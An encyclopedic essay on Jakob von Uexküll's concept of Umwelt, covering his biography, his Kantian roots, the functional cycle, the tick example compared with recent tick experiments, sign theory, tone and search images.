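# Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt in Ecology, Cybernetics and Philosophy of Mind

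## Uexküll's life, his opponents and his debt to Kant

Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) was a Baltic German biologist who held that every animal lives in its own world, made up of what it can perceive and what it can act on. He called such a world an Umwelt (plural Umwelten). A butterfly in a meadow finds flowers by colour and scent and lands on them to drink. An earthworm in the same square metre has no eyes and meets the same plants as roots and dead leaves, so the colour of the petals doesn't affect what it does. Uexküll (1934), in *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, asked his readers to imagine a soap bubble around each creature, filled with what that creature alone perceives. Anyone who could step into one of the bubbles would find many of the meadow's colours gone and its parts in new relations.

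An animal's perception world (Merkwelt) is everything it perceives, and its effect world (Wirkwelt) is everything it acts on or produces by acting. Together the two form a closed unit, the Umwelt. The surroundings (Umgebung) are what a human observer sees around the animal, whether or not any of it matters to the animal. Uexküll treated these surroundings as the human's own Umwelt, not as the physical world as it is. *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, another translation of the same book, describes them as "nothing else but our own, human environment". A zoologist who compares an animal's Umwelt with its surroundings is therefore comparing it with the zoologist's own Umwelt.

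The inner world (Innenwelt) is the organisation inside the animal that links perceiving to acting. In *Theoretical Biology*, Uexküll (1926) divided it into a part that receives impressions and a part that distributes effects to the organs of movement. He was more careful about animals' private feelings than the term or his reputation suggests. A biologist can establish that some rule governs what happens in an animal's central nervous system, but we have "absolutely no knowledge", he wrote, of whether the animal is aware of this.

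Translators have never agreed on how to translate Umwelt. It literally means "around-world", as Schnödl and Sprenger (2021) note in *Uexküll's Surroundings*. The 1926 English edition of *Theoretical Biology* uses "surrounding-world", and Claire Schiller's 1957 version of the meadow passage uses "phenomenal world" and "self-world". Joseph D. O'Neil, who translated the 2010 English edition of *A Foray*, chose "environment", partly because it is the literal equivalent and partly to echo the distinction between system and environment in systems theory. O'Neil admitted that the fit is imperfect, since an Umwelt is an order that the subject constructs and so is closer to what systems theorists call the system.

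Translating *Umwelt* as "environment" also causes confusion because "environment" and "surroundings" are near synonyms in ordinary English. When the 2010 edition describes an animal's environment as a piece cut out of its surroundings, a reader can easily take this for a remark about size. Uexküll's institute in Hamburg becomes an "Institute for Environmental Research", a name that suggests work such as testing water quality.

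### Life and books

Uexküll came from an aristocratic family in Estonia, then part of the Russian Empire, and began to study zoology at Dorpat (now Tartu) in 1884. *History and significance of Jakob von Uexküll and of his institute* (Rüting, 2004) reports that a teacher there put him off the subject by speculating about the ancestry of animals. He left with the degree of candidate and never took another academic examination. In 1890 (Schnödl and Sprenger give 1888) he moved to Heidelberg to work under the physiologist Wilhelm Kühne. He thought physiologists ran experiments where zoologists guessed, and he introduced himself to Kühne as a "deserter from biology".

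Uexküll started with experiments on the nerves of frogs, which *Mind After Uexküll* (Feiten, 2020) dates to 1891. From 1892 to 1903 he spent many months of each year at the Zoological Station in Naples, where he adapted Kühne's frog methods to octopuses, sea urchins, brittle stars and peanut worms. In 1899 he went to Paris to learn from Étienne-Jules Marey, who had built a camera that recorded animals in motion. Uexküll bought one and used it to record starfish and dragonflies. In 1899 and 1900 he also stayed in Dar es Salaam, on the East African coast, to study sea urchins again.

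In an 1899 paper, Uexküll and his Naples colleagues Albrecht Bethe and Theodor Beer attacked the use of human terms in sensory physiology and proposed neutral replacements, such as "photoreception" for seeing. Rüting, drawing on the historian Anne Harrington, credits the paper with a broad influence on Ivan Pavlov's work on reflexes in Russia and on American behaviourism, which Uexküll would spend much of his career opposing.

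For most of that career he had no salary. Anton Dohrn, the head of the Naples station, turned down his application for a post. Heidelberg gave him an honorary doctorate in 1907 for his work on muscles, but when he applied in 1913 to head the new Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Biology, most of the biologists there rejected him. His family's wealth had let him live as a gentleman scientist with portable equipment, but the family lost most of its property in the First World War and the Russian Revolution.

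Otto Cohnheim (later Kestner), a former pupil who had become professor of physiology in Hamburg, suggested Uexküll as the man to revive the neglected aquarium of the city's old zoo. Uexküll was past sixty, and this was his first paid position. He opened a laboratory in a kiosk beside the aquarium in 1925 and turned it into the Institut für Umweltforschung (institute for Umwelt research) in 1926. By 1934 its members had published more than 70 papers. Established zoologists still doubted that Umwelt research was a legitimate subject and refused to examine his students, many of whom went to Kiel for their examinations. Schnödl and Sprenger found in newly published records that in 1933 and 1934 Uexküll sought a place for his ideas in the Nazi state more actively than earlier biographers had supposed. He retired to Capri in 1940 and died there in 1944.

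Most of the theory is in four books. In *Umwelt und Innenwelt der Tiere* (1909, "Umwelt and inner world of animals"), Uexküll introduced Umwelt as a technical term and distinguished it from an organism's surroundings. He also devoted a chapter to the observer, reasoning that anyone who studies how animals perceive is a perceiving animal too. For the second edition, in 1921, he replaced the chapter on reflexes with one on the functional cycle, the loop that runs from an object through the sense organs to an action on that object.

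He had first sketched that loop in *Theoretische Biologie* (1920), his attempt at a general foundation for biology and the most openly philosophical of the four. The 1926 English translation is based on this first edition and therefore differs substantially from the second German edition of 1928, which he completely rewrote.

*Streifzüge durch die Umwelten von Tieren und Menschen* (1934) is a short popular book with pictures by Georg Kriszat. It contributed many examples, above all the tick, and extended the approach to topics such as territory, companions and the search for a missing object. In *Bedeutungslehre* (1940, "Theory of meaning"), Uexküll turned from the world of the single animal to the way organisms fit one another, which he described as a musical composition. O'Neil points out that nature itself becomes a kind of overarching subject here, in apparent contrast to the earlier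 emphasis on individual animals.

### The machine theory of life

Uexküll's chief opponents were biologists and physiologists who held what he called the machine theory of living beings. He described their position in terms of tools. Some tools, such as spectacles and microphones, help people perceive, and others, such as lathes and cars, help them get things done. According to the machine theory, an animal is a collection of both kinds, connected by a control device.

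Uexküll objected that a scientist who describes an animal as a bundle of tools leaves out "the subject who uses these aids", whom he called the operator. A telescope, for example, needs someone to look through it. In his view, the behaviourists, psychologists who explained behaviour without referring to inner states, had made the same omission with human beings when they treated sensation and will as mere appearance.

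Uexküll presented the dispute as an imaginary argument between a physiologist and a biologist about the tick. The physiologist describes a reflex arc in which a receptor admits certain influences and screens out the rest, excitation travels along nerves, and a muscle moves a leg. In his view, each motion causes the next, as in any machine, and there is no operator. The biologist replies that the arc carries a stimulus, and that a stimulus requires a subject to perceive it.

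Uexküll took the evidence for this reply from Johannes Müller, a nineteenth-century physiologist. A muscle responds to any disturbance by contracting, and the optic nerve produces a sensation of light whether light, pressure or an electric current excites it. A bell's clapper, by contrast, does its work only if something swings it in the right way, and it responds to heat or acid like any other piece of metal. Uexküll concluded that because living cells respond to every disturbance in their own way, each cell must be a small operator that perceives and acts.

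The argument is weaker than it looks. Müller's findings show that a response depends on the receiver as well as on the cause, which is enough to start comparing the sensory worlds of different species, but they do not show that anyone perceives. An electric doorbell rings the same way whether a finger, an elbow or a falling branch presses the button, and nobody concludes that it has noticed something. The objection that mechanism leaves something out still stands, because a complete list of the motions between receptor and muscle does not state how things are for the animal. A mechanist can answer that in the case of a tick there may be nothing further to state, and the reflex arc alone cannot settle whether the mechanist is right.

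According to Feiten's *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (2022), Uexküll still held the view he later opposed at the start of the 1890s, believing that mechanical principles could explain biological phenomena. By the turn of the century, his own results and Hans Driesch's experiments on sea urchin embryos had led him to abandon it.

Uexküll continued to experiment and did not want to abolish physiology. From 1905 he held that physiologists should look for causes, while biologists should ask how an animal's organs and abilities serve its life. *Theoretical Biology* illustrates this with a beetle. If every motion passes its effects on from atom to atom, a beetle's step must in principle have consequences as far away as the Dog Star. Uexküll did not dispute the physics, but he thought it did no justice to the beetle's foot, whose construction makes sense only in light of its use for running,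 leaping, climbing or holding on by suction.

### Two ideas from Kant

Uexküll took the philosophical basis for his claim that a subject belongs in biology from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Kant argued that the senses supply the material of experience and the mind actively gives it form, by placing it in space and time and connecting it through concepts such as cause and effect. Without this contribution from the subject, there would be no experience of objects.

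If everything we experience already has this form, we cannot find out what things are like without it. Kant called things considered apart from our way of experiencing them "things in themselves", and held that we can think that they exist but cannot know what they are like. He also held that all human beings give their experience the same basic form, so the world they experience is shared and they can agree about what they find in it.

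In the introduction to *Theoretical Biology*, Uexküll wrote that "all reality is subjective appearance". Rüting stresses that he did not deny that a physical world exists. He rejected the claim that it has the same significance for every subject. In the same book he defined the task of biology as "expanding in two directions the results of Kant's investigations". Feiten (2020) treats this passage as central to Uexküll's thought.

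Uexküll extended Kant's question about what the mind contributes to experience in two directions. He asked what part the sense organs and the central nervous system play in that contribution, which can be studied in the laboratory. He also extended the question to animals, as subjects with their own relations to objects. If organs help to shape experience, then creatures with different organs should experience the world differently, and there will be as many worlds to investigate as there are kinds of body, or even individual bodies.

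Uexküll explained our experience of three-dimensional space partly by an organ in the inner ear. Kant would have had reason to object, because he was looking for conditions that must hold before any experience is possible, and anatomy cannot reveal them. For this reason, Feiten (2022) denies that Uexküll's method is Kantian at all. Uexküll did not simply confuse the two approaches. In a 1913 essay collection, he treated Kant's account of space as out of date because physiologists had since found the organ responsible. He presented himself as Kant's faithful successor only in later works.

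A harder problem is that the programme seems circular. The eyes and nerves that a biologist examines are objects in the biologist's own Umwelt. By Uexküll's principles they are themselves appearances, so they can hardly explain from outside how appearances arise. He accepted the premise, writing in a 1926 passage quoted by Cheung that the observing subject "can never be eliminated" and that scientists can only keep their own additions to a minimum. In 1940 he extended this to physics, writing that atoms and electrons, too, "will always remain only perception marks of our senses and ideas". These admissions do not remove the circularity, but they limit his claim to one about how biologists can compare Umwelten only as they appear to human investigators.

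Kant's influence also supports a reading of Umwelt that conflicts with some of Uexküll's own sentences. On this constructive reading, the subject shapes its experience, so an Umwelt is a world of experience that the organism itself produces. But Uexküll's description of an Umwelt as a "piece cut out" of the surroundings suggests a selective reading, on which it is the part of the physical world to which an organism is sensitive. Feiten (2020) finds both readings in Uexküll, regards the constructive one as the heart of the project, and reports that most later authors have used the selective one. Tests of what an animal's senses and muscles respond to can establish an Umwelt in the selective sense, but the constructive sense requires a further step, from what the animal can detect to what it experiences.

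## The functional cycle and the example of the tick

The reflex arc runs one way, from receptor to muscle. Uexküll's functional cycle continues from the muscle to the object the animal acts on and back to the receptor, so an action changes what the animal perceives next. His best-known example, which opens the 1934 book, is a tick that waits on a twig for a mammal to pass.

### Once round the cycle

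The cycle begins with an object that has some property the animal's receptors can pick up. In an example from Shores (2017), a cow eats a flower, and the property that matters is mainly the flower's taste. The stimulus is the action of chemicals from the flower on receptors in the cow's mouth. Cells in the cow's brain respond with a signal, the perception sign. The sign arises inside the cow, but the cow treats the taste as a property of the flower, and this property is the perception mark. In Uexküll's human example, the sensation "blue" becomes the blueness of the sky, and we recognise the sky by it. Brentari (2013), in *How to make worlds with signs*, adds that we place our sensations outside ourselves without noticing, which is why we take them for features of the world.

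The perception mark leads to an action, here biting and chewing. Uexküll said little about how this happens. He wrote that processes in the perceiving part of the brain bring about impulses in the acting part by "induction", and added that "we do not know what that is". In 1909 he had still tried to explain how nerves keep different stimuli apart, by the paths the excitation takes and by how strong a stimulus must be to trigger it. Brentari shows that Uexküll had largely dropped such questions by the 1930s.

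Chewing leaves an effect mark on the flower. The rest of the plant, which Uexküll called the counterstructure, connects the properties that the cow tastes to those that its teeth work on, so a change to one set can change the other. Uexküll summarized the result in a rule: "The effect mark extinguishes the perception mark."

Shores finds three meanings of "extinguishes" in the example of the cow. Chewing destroys the properties that the cow tasted. The flower also changes from a thing in the field into food, so the cow no longer needs the marks that identified it as something to eat. And a full cow loses interest in food. An experimenter could separate some of these by offering the cow a second, fresh flower. If the cow ignores it, the change is in the cow, because the second flower still has its taste. Uexküll's rule covers all three cases but doesn't predict which will occur.

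His son, the physician Thure von Uexküll (2004), added in *Eye witnessing Jakob von Uexküll's Umwelttheory* that the effect cancels the perception, and a new cycle starts, if the meaning the animal gave the object was appropriate. This allows for mistakes, in which an animal acts on a mark, fails to get the change that should follow, and has to do something else.

The reflex arc cannot represent such a failure, because it ends when the muscle contracts, whatever the contraction achieves. But the return path doesn't refute the machine theory, because a physiologist could accept every step of the cycle and describe it as a chain of reflexes, in which each movement exposes the animal to the next stimulus. Engineers later built machines that work in broadly similar loops. Uexküll conceded that the tick's behaviour is "no doubt a case of three reflexes", but he complained that anyone satisfied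 with this description had missed the real problem of why the tick responds to these three stimuli and no others.

### The tick's three cycles

A tick hatches without sex organs or a full set of legs, and at this stage it feeds on cold-blooded animals such as lizards. After several moults, the adult female mates and climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her upward. There she waits until a small mammal runs underneath or a larger one brushes her off. Uexküll divided what happens next into three functional cycles, with the tick as subject and the mammal as object.

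| Cue | Action | What ends the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smell of butyric acid from the mammal's skin glands | The tick lets go and drops | Impact on the hair, which gives rise to a touch cue |
| Touch of the hair | The tick runs about | Warmth at the first bare patch of skin |
| Warmth of the bare skin | The tick bores in | Not specified; the description of the cycles stops as the boring begins |

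The blood meal is her last. She drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies.

The tick fits the rule about extinction less well than the cow does. A mammal still gives off butyric acid after a tick has landed on it, so the first cue remains, and the tick stops responding to it because another cue has taken over. The warmth that ends the second cycle was also there before the tick walked into it. In both cases, the tick's movement changes its own position far more than it changes the mammal.

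Uexküll also described the steps in two different orders. In the life history at the start of the book, the tick first senses whether it has landed on something warm and then uses touch to find a hairless spot. If it has landed on something cold, it has missed its prey and must climb back up. In the analysis into cycles, touch comes second and warmth third. Only the first version includes a check for error. Letting warmth act twice, once on landing and once at the bare skin, would easily combine the two versions, but there would then be four steps.

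Uexküll wanted the example to establish two general points, the first of which concerns reliability. A mammal's body gives off hundreds of physical and chemical effects, but the tick responds to only three, each at its own point in the sequence. With so few cues, it has few opportunities to be distracted. Uexküll thought that the poverty of the tick's Umwelt makes its actions certain, and that "certainty is more important than riches".

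Uexküll also held that a simple animal fits its Umwelt as perfectly as a complex animal fits a complex one. He knew that most ticks never meet a mammal. In a note he explained that a species generally has an Umwelt as favourable as possible and surroundings as unfavourable as possible, since otherwise it would soon crowd out every other species. This protects the thesis, but if an Umwelt contains only what an animal can perceive and act on, and every failure to find food is blamed on the surroundings, hardly any observation could show a bad fit. The thesis works better as a warning to zoologists not to treat an animal with few senses as a defective version of one with many.

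Uexküll was, as usual, cautious about animals' private feelings. He compared the tick to a gourmet who picks the raisins out of a cake, and asked only what matters to each, not how it tastes or smells to them.

### What ticks respond to

Uexküll wrote about "the tick", but there are hundreds of species, and they don't all find hosts in the same way. His description best fits *Ixodes ricinus*, the common European tick that carries Lyme disease. Much of the recent experimental work is on other species.

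Most of the research concerns Haller's organ, a sense organ on each of the tick's front legs. It consists of an open pit and a covered capsule with a small opening. Most of a tick's smell-sensitive hairs are in this organ, according to the review *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction*. Consistent with this, amputation experiments reported in *Tick Haller's Organ, a New Paradigm for Arthropod Olfaction* found that American dog ticks without hind legs avoided a surface treated with the insect repellent DEET, while those without front legs mostly did not.

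The organ also detects heat from a distance. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, released lone star ticks in the middle of a box one metre long, with a metal plate at each end. When one plate was at 37 °C and the other at room temperature, 40 of 48 females were within 10 cm of the warm plate after five minutes, one was near the cool plate and seven were in between. Males did much the same, and so did American dog ticks of both sexes.

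To find out whether the ticks were following warm air or radiant heat, Carr and Salgado covered the plates with aluminium foil, which gives off almost no radiant heat, and the preference disappeared. A plastic film that blocked air currents but let infrared radiation through made no significant difference. Ticks also showed no preference after the researchers sealed their capsules with wax. An earlier study had concluded that ticks ignore radiant heat, but its supposed heat source was a layer of cellophane over foil. When Carr and Salgado rebuilt it around water at 37 °C, their thermal camera read only 24.6 °C, so those earlier ticks had probably had very little heat to respond to.

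In a further test, the ticks started one metre from the plate. With the plate at 40 °C, 76 of 88 set off towards it at once, compared with 45 of 88 when it was at room temperature. Carr and Salgado estimate that a tick could detect a human from up to four metres away under ideal conditions. They reached this figure by scaling up from a 10 cm plate to a human torso, and did not test it directly.

In these species, warmth can steer the tick towards an animal, whereas Uexküll thought it mattered only after the tick had reached one. Other details of the experiment fit his account better. A plate at 30 °C, though clearly warmer than the room, attracted the ticks no more than an unheated one. Heat also gave the ticks a direction without making them walk faster. Carr and Salgado had already set them searching by shaking their container and breathing on them, since the carbon dioxide in breath triggers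 host-seeking. So one cue rouses the tick and another guides it, much as in Uexküll's sequence, though the cues and their order differ.

Uexküll's account of butyric acid has less experimental support. In *Sensing of Volatile Organic Compounds by Haller’s Structure in Ixodidae Tick*, Mandal, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested the Indian cattle tick *Haemaphysalis darjeeling* in a chamber with eight arms, four of which contained a chemical on filter paper. Ammonia, carbon dioxide, propanoic acid and pentanoic acid attracted the ticks, but butyric acid repelled them, although its molecule has only one more carbon atom than propanoic acid and one fewer than pentanoic acid.

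This result doesn't prove that the tick avoids butyric acid on a cow. Mandal and colleagues ran the behavioural tests with 2% solutions, which may be far stronger than anything an animal's skin gives off, and a smell that attracts at low strength can repel at high strength. The result does show that butyric acid doesn't attract every tick at every concentration. Neither this experiment nor Carr and Salgado's tested Uexküll's actual claim that the smell makes a waiting tick let go of its twig.

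*Ixodes ricinus* responds to more cues than Uexküll listed. In *Static electricity passively attracts ticks onto hosts*, England, Lihou and Robert (2023) name vibrations, radiant heat, host smell and a sudden fall in light as triggers of questing, in which a tick gets ready to seize a passing host. The tick can thus respond to a shadow even though it has no eyes, and Uexküll's description of it as "deaf" understates its sensitivity to vibration.

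Not all ticks sit and wait for a host. Lone star and American dog ticks ambush hosts at some times in their lives and walk after them at others, as Carr and Salgado note. *Hyalomma* ticks can travel up to 100 metres to reach a host, according to Heilpraxisnet's *Bislang keine gefürchteten Tropenkrankheiten durch eingewanderte Zecken*. For a tick that hunts this way, the cycle of smelling and dropping would have to be replaced by one in which the tick keeps correcting its course as it walks.

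Uexküll also described the tick as hurling itself at its victim. Ticks can't jump, but the static charge that animals pick up as they move may pull ticks through the air. England and colleagues tested this by placing live *Ixodes ricinus* nymphs, the stage before adulthood, on a metal plate 3 mm below a small electrode. At 750 volts, which they consider conservative for a charged animal, 15 of 20 nymphs flew up to the electrode, typically in under a second. None of the 20 did so with the voltage off. Positive and negative voltages worked about equally well, which suggests that the attraction comes from the field separating charges within the tick's body and doesn't depend on any charge the tick already carries.

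Some later tests used freshly dead ticks, so that the animals couldn't hold on to the plate, and these crossed the gap too. This part of the journey therefore requires no perception or action by the tick. England and colleagues suggest that ticks might also sense electric fields and use them as a cue, but they haven't tested this. They also haven't measured how often static lifts ticks onto animals in the wild, although their computer models of a charged cow near vegetation give fields strong enough to do it.

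Uexküll's account of what the tick does once it reaches its host needs smaller corrections. *Ixodes ricinus* scratches the skin with each of its paired jaws in turn, rather than simply boring into it. The jaws then bend and pull back together to draw in a barbed lower mouthpart, which anchors the tick for about a week. TU Braunschweig's *Wie Zecken in die Haut kommen* shows this process in film and microscope images. Uexküll also reported that a tick will drink any liquid of the right temperature through an artificial membrane, and concluded that it has no sense of taste, but the observation shows only that taste doesn't stop it from drinking under those conditions.

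### The eighteen-year fast

The most famous detail of the story is Uexküll's report that the Zoological Institute in Rostock had kept alive ticks that had already gone eighteen years without food. He used the figure to argue that time must stand still for a waiting tick.

Uexküll named no researcher or species in his account of the Rostock ticks, and he didn't say how many ticks there were or how anyone had kept track of them. His note to the passage describes how the female's anatomy suits a long wait, with the sperm bundled in capsules until mammal's blood reaches her stomach, but it cites no publication about the Rostock ticks. Later retellings that rest on this passage add no evidence.

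The best comparison is with some East African ticks of the species *Argas brumpti* that Julian Shepherd, an entomologist at Binghamton University in New York State, received as a gift in 1976. According to the university's *Ticks survive for 27 years in entomologist's lab*, they went eight years without food and lived for 27 years in total. Shepherd told the German broadcaster DW that he stopped feeding them because they needed blood from animals larger than mice. He had not planned a starvation experiment.

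The Weather Network's *Meet the tick that lives for 27 years* quotes Shepherd's paper as calling the ticks' lifespan "apparently a record for any species of tick". If that is right, the Rostock ticks' eighteen-year fast would equal two thirds of the longest known tick life. Shepherd's ticks are also soft ticks, which feed many times as adults, while Uexküll's tick takes one large meal and dies. Their eight-year fast is therefore weak evidence that Uexküll's tick could survive eighteen years without food.

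Uexküll's remark about stored sperm has held up better. At least one of Shepherd's females laid eggs four years or more after the last male had died. Ticks can survive long waits, but the figure of eighteen years is anecdotal without a record from Rostock.

### How much the theory needs the tick

Several parts of Uexküll's example are accurate. Some ticks do wait in ambush, they respond to only a few of the cues a mammal gives off, and different cues guide different steps toward a meal. But ticks are not limited to three cues, they do not leap onto their hosts, and butyric acid is not the signal for ticks in general. The claim that ticks survived eighteen years without food should also be left out unless someone finds the original record.

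The concept of Umwelt doesn't depend on any of these. It requires that an animal respond to some properties of its surroundings and not to others. The ticks that ignored a plate at 30 °C and walked to one at 37 °C are better evidence for that than anything in Uexküll's story. The functional cycle also requires that the animal's action produce its next cue. This is plausible for ticks, since a tick can't touch hair until it has reached its host, but none of the experiments described here followed a single tick from the twig to the skin.

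The claim that a poor Umwelt makes for certain action is harder to defend, because it depends on how poor the tick's Umwelt really is. A tick that can detect a mammal by its breath, heat, vibration and shadow may still notice it when one cue is missing. The tick's reliability could come from this overlap and owe little to the poverty of its Umwelt. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to remove cues one at a time and count how many ticks still reach a host. Carr and Salgado have taken a step in this direction by showing that a dose of DEET that abolished the ticks' response to heat left their response to carbon dioxide intact.

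Static electricity raises a different difficulty, because it may help determine which ticks get a meal. As far as anyone knows, the tick neither perceives the electric field nor does anything to produce it, so the field belongs to the tick's surroundings and not to its Umwelt. A complete description of the Umwelt would therefore omit the field, even though an ecologist would have to include it to predict how many ticks end up on cattle.

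## How a stimulus becomes a meaningful object

Uexküll thought that the nervous system first turns a stimulus into a sign, which the subject experiences as a property of something outside itself. That thing then takes on a meaning that depends on what the subject can do with it. For example, the warmth of a cow's skin enters a tick's Umwelt, and by the time the tick acts on it, the warmth has become a place to bore in. By contrast, a static electric field can lift the tick onto the cow without entering its Umwelt.

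### From nerve signal to property

Uexküll explained the first step with a bell ringing in front of a person. Sound waves travel to the ear, which turns them into nerve impulses that run to the brain. There, certain cells produce a perception sign, and the person hears a ringing that belongs to the bell across the room. Uexküll assigned the waves to physics and the impulses to physiology, and called the last stage "quasi-mental". If light from the bell also reaches the eye, the sounds and colours join into one perception image.

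In a 1909 passage that Brentari quotes, Uexküll wrote that outside stimuli are "altogether translated into a nervous sign language". A nerve impulse indicates that something has hit a receptor, but not what the stimulus was like. Uexküll thought that in higher animals the arrangement of active nerve fibres could represent the arrangement of points outside. Even so, he considered it "totally indifferent" whether a circle outside excites a circle or a triangle of fibres.

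This view owes much to two German physiologists. Johannes Müller's findings on the optic nerve implied that a sensation can't be a copy of its cause. Hermann von Helmholtz described the qualities we sense as signs of outside events. In *Theoretical Biology*, Uexküll started from Helmholtz's view and wrote that the signs change in parallel with the events, while the events themselves remain unknown to us.

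Helmholtz's version allows the animal to learn more than the 1909 passage suggests. A sign that varies with its cause can guide an animal even if it doesn't resemble that cause, just as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge because its needle moves with the petrol level. But Brentari points out that the animal can't check the sign against the object independently, as a driver could by putting a stick into the tank. Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian zoologist who corresponded with Uexküll, objected in a 1948 seminar that this left "a kind of monadology", alluding to Leibniz's theory that the world consists of minds with no windows onto one another.

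Uexküll called the subject's placing of its signs in the world *Hinausverlegung*, "outward placement". Shores (2017), in *Uexküll (3.5) Theoretical Biology, “The Indications”, summary*, quotes his statement that "the subjective qualities build up the objective world". Uexküll also thought that these qualities have a fixed order before they become properties of any particular thing. For example, the distance between a given low note and a given high note is always the same, whatever instrument plays them. Attention then combines separate properties into a single object, which can itself serve as a perception mark. Someone who turns right at the red house uses the whole house as a mark, without first having to assemble it from its colour and corners.

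Uexküll sometimes wrote as if perception signs left the head, for instance that they come together "outside the animal's body". Nothing actually leaves the head, but the phrase makes sense as a description of how things appear, since we hear the ringing as coming from the bell. As an explanation it is incomplete. Uexküll could say a good deal about the sound waves and something about the nerves, but he did little more than name the step from nerve signal to ringing bell.

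### How biosemiotics adopted Uexküll

Uexküll's language of signs made him influential after his death in biosemiotics, the study of signs in living things, and many biosemioticians regard him as a founder of their field. In 1979 the American semiotician Thomas Sebeok called him a "neglected figure in the history of semiotic inquiry". Sebeok also called him a "cryptosemiotician", meaning someone whose work is about signs but who doesn't know of a discipline devoted to them. Hemann (2023), in *Sinnlichkeit and Planmäßigkeit*, accepts that it is anachronistic to call Uexküll a semiotician.

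*Semiotics and Jakob von Uexküll's concept of umwelt* (Deely, 2004) gives a participant's account of the adoption. Sebeok brought Uexküll's son Thure to speak at the 1982 meeting of the Semiotic Society of America in Buffalo. The following spring he proposed that they write a manifesto with Deely and Martin Krampen to show that the study of signs could reunite the natural and human sciences. It appeared in 1984. Three years later, Thure von Uexküll's chapter *The Sign Theory of Jakob von Uexküll* (1987) appeared in *Classics of Semiotics*, which he and Sebeok helped edit.

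Biosemioticians extended Uexküll's theory. According to Hemann, their main thesis, named after Sebeok, is that sign processes occur wherever there is life and nowhere else. Uexküll also distinguished between living things that have an Umwelt and those that don't. In 1940 he wrote that plants have no functional cycles, because they lack sense organs and a nervous system, and he gave them a "dwelling-shell" instead of an Umwelt. He credited slime mould cells with a small Umwelt while they crawl about separately and eat bacteria, but with only a dwelling-shell once they have climbed on top of one another and formed a stalk. He did think that plants select among outside influences and use them, as a dandelion seed uses the wind, so Sebeok's thesis builds on something in Uexküll's text.

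Writing the manifesto also led to what Deely recalls as a nearly acrimonious exchange about Kant. Deely was trained in the thought of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. On Aquinas's account, as Deely presents it, things act on the senses and reveal some of their aspects, and the animal then sorts what it senses into things to seek, avoid or ignore. Much about things remains unknown to animals and people, but nothing is unknowable in principle. Deely could therefore keep the concept of Umwelt and reject the Kantian theory of sensation that Uexküll had built it on. If this position is coherent, one can accept that animals live among signs without accepting Uexküll's view of reality.

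### Tone

A perception image is only part of what an object is for an animal. Uexküll held that the actions an animal can perform with the object give it a further quality, which he called its tone. We see that a chair is for sitting on as directly as we see its colour, although sitting is not something that light can carry to the eye.

His clearest evidence comes from a hermit crab, which lives in an empty snail shell and carries sea anemones on it as protection against squid. Uexküll described what such a crab does with an anemone in three situations:

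| What the crab lacks | What it does with the anemone | Tone of the anemone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The anemones on its shell | Puts it on the shell | Protection |
| Its shell as well | Tries to crawl into it, without success | Dwelling |
| Food, though it has a shell and an anemone | Starts to eat it | Feeding |

The anemone is the same each time, so the difference must come from the crab. This is a good argument against the view that a given stimulus always produces a given reflex, but it is weaker evidence for how the anemone appears to the crab. Uexküll inferred the tone from what the crab did, so he couldn't then use the tone to explain why the crab did it. A physiologist could say that hunger changes which response the anemone triggers, without mentioning how the anemone appears to the crab. By contrast, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in a lecture note that Brentari quotes,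 found "a beginning of culture" in the crab's changing use of one object.

Experience can also give things a tone. Uexküll described a dog that had learned to jump onto a chair when it heard the word "chair". When the experimenters removed the chair and repeated the command, the dog jumped onto boxes, shelves and overturned footstools. These had acquired a sitting tone for the dog, though many would have made poor seats for a person. In Dar es Salaam, Uexküll asked a young man from the African interior to climb a ladder, and the man replied that he saw only bars and holes. After watching someone else climb it, he could climb it at once, and from then on he recognised ladders as things to climb.

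Uexküll's most elaborate example of tone is an oak. An old forester sees it as a certain number of cords of timber. A little girl, whose forest is full of gnomes, is terrified by the wicked face she sees in its bulging bark. The oak gives a fox a roof over its den among the roots and gives an owl protection in its branches. The bark beetle feeds under the bark and lays its eggs there. Even the hardness of the wood varies from one animal to another. The ichneumon wasp pushes its egg-laying tube through the wood as if it were butter to lay its eggs in the beetle's larvae. Uexküll wrote that anyone who tried to add all these oaks together would get only chaos.

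The oak example illustrates Uexküll's theory but does not test it. He observed where a fox digs and an owl perches, and conjectured what the tree means to each animal. Some of the differences can also be explained without a theory of tone. Wood of the same hardness can resist a fox's paw and yield to a wasp's drill because the two tools work differently. The girl's fear is harder to explain this way, since nothing about the bark or her body makes the tree dangerous.

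Uexküll also claimed that an animal can distinguish as many objects as it can perform actions. He had a picture of a room painted three times, using colours to show the tones its contents have for a person, a dog and a housefly. The person's version includes a bookcase for reading and a desk for writing, which are only obstacles to the dog. For the fly, nearly everything is something to run on, apart from the lamp and the food and dishes on the table. The rule fits the hermit crab only if the anemone counts as three objects, one for each thing the crab does with it. Uexküll might have accepted that, but the rule would then be more a definition of "object" than a finding about animals.

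Tone resembles what the American psychologist James Gibson called an affordance, an action that the environment makes possible for an animal. *Defining the Environment in Organism–Environment Systems* (Corris, 2020) gives the example of a flower that affords landing to a honeybee. Affordances depend on an animal's body and abilities, but Gibson, a realist, regarded them as features of the environment itself. Feiten quotes a description of affordances as "organism-relative without being organism-dependent". A chair of the right height affords sitting to an adult even when the adult prefers to stand.

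The hermit crab shows how an object's tone differs from what the object affords. An anemone that a crab can eat affords eating whether or not the crab is hungry, but it has a feeding tone only for a crab that is looking for food. A crab without a shell can't live in an anemone, so the anemone affords it no dwelling, yet Uexküll said the anemone had a dwelling tone because the crab tried to get in. An animal can therefore be wrong about what an object affords, but it is much less clear how it could be wrong about the object's tone, which depends on what the animal is about to do.

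### The search image

While Uexküll was staying with a host, an earthenware water jug stood at his place at lunch every day. One day the butler broke it and put out a glass carafe instead. Uexküll looked for the jug and couldn't see any water on the table. Scattered gleams of light on the knives and plates came together to form a carafe only after his host assured him that the water was in its usual place. He concluded that his search image, the image of the jug he was looking for, had wiped out the perception image of the carafe in front of him.

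Often we aren't looking for any particular thing. Someone who wants to sit down will accept a chair, a bench or a low wall, and Uexküll said that such a person has a search tone but no search image. He thought a hungry toad starts out the same way, ready for any kind of food. If it then eats an earthworm, it will snap at a matchstick, which is shaped roughly like a worm. If its first meal is a spider, it will snap at an ant or a bit of moss.

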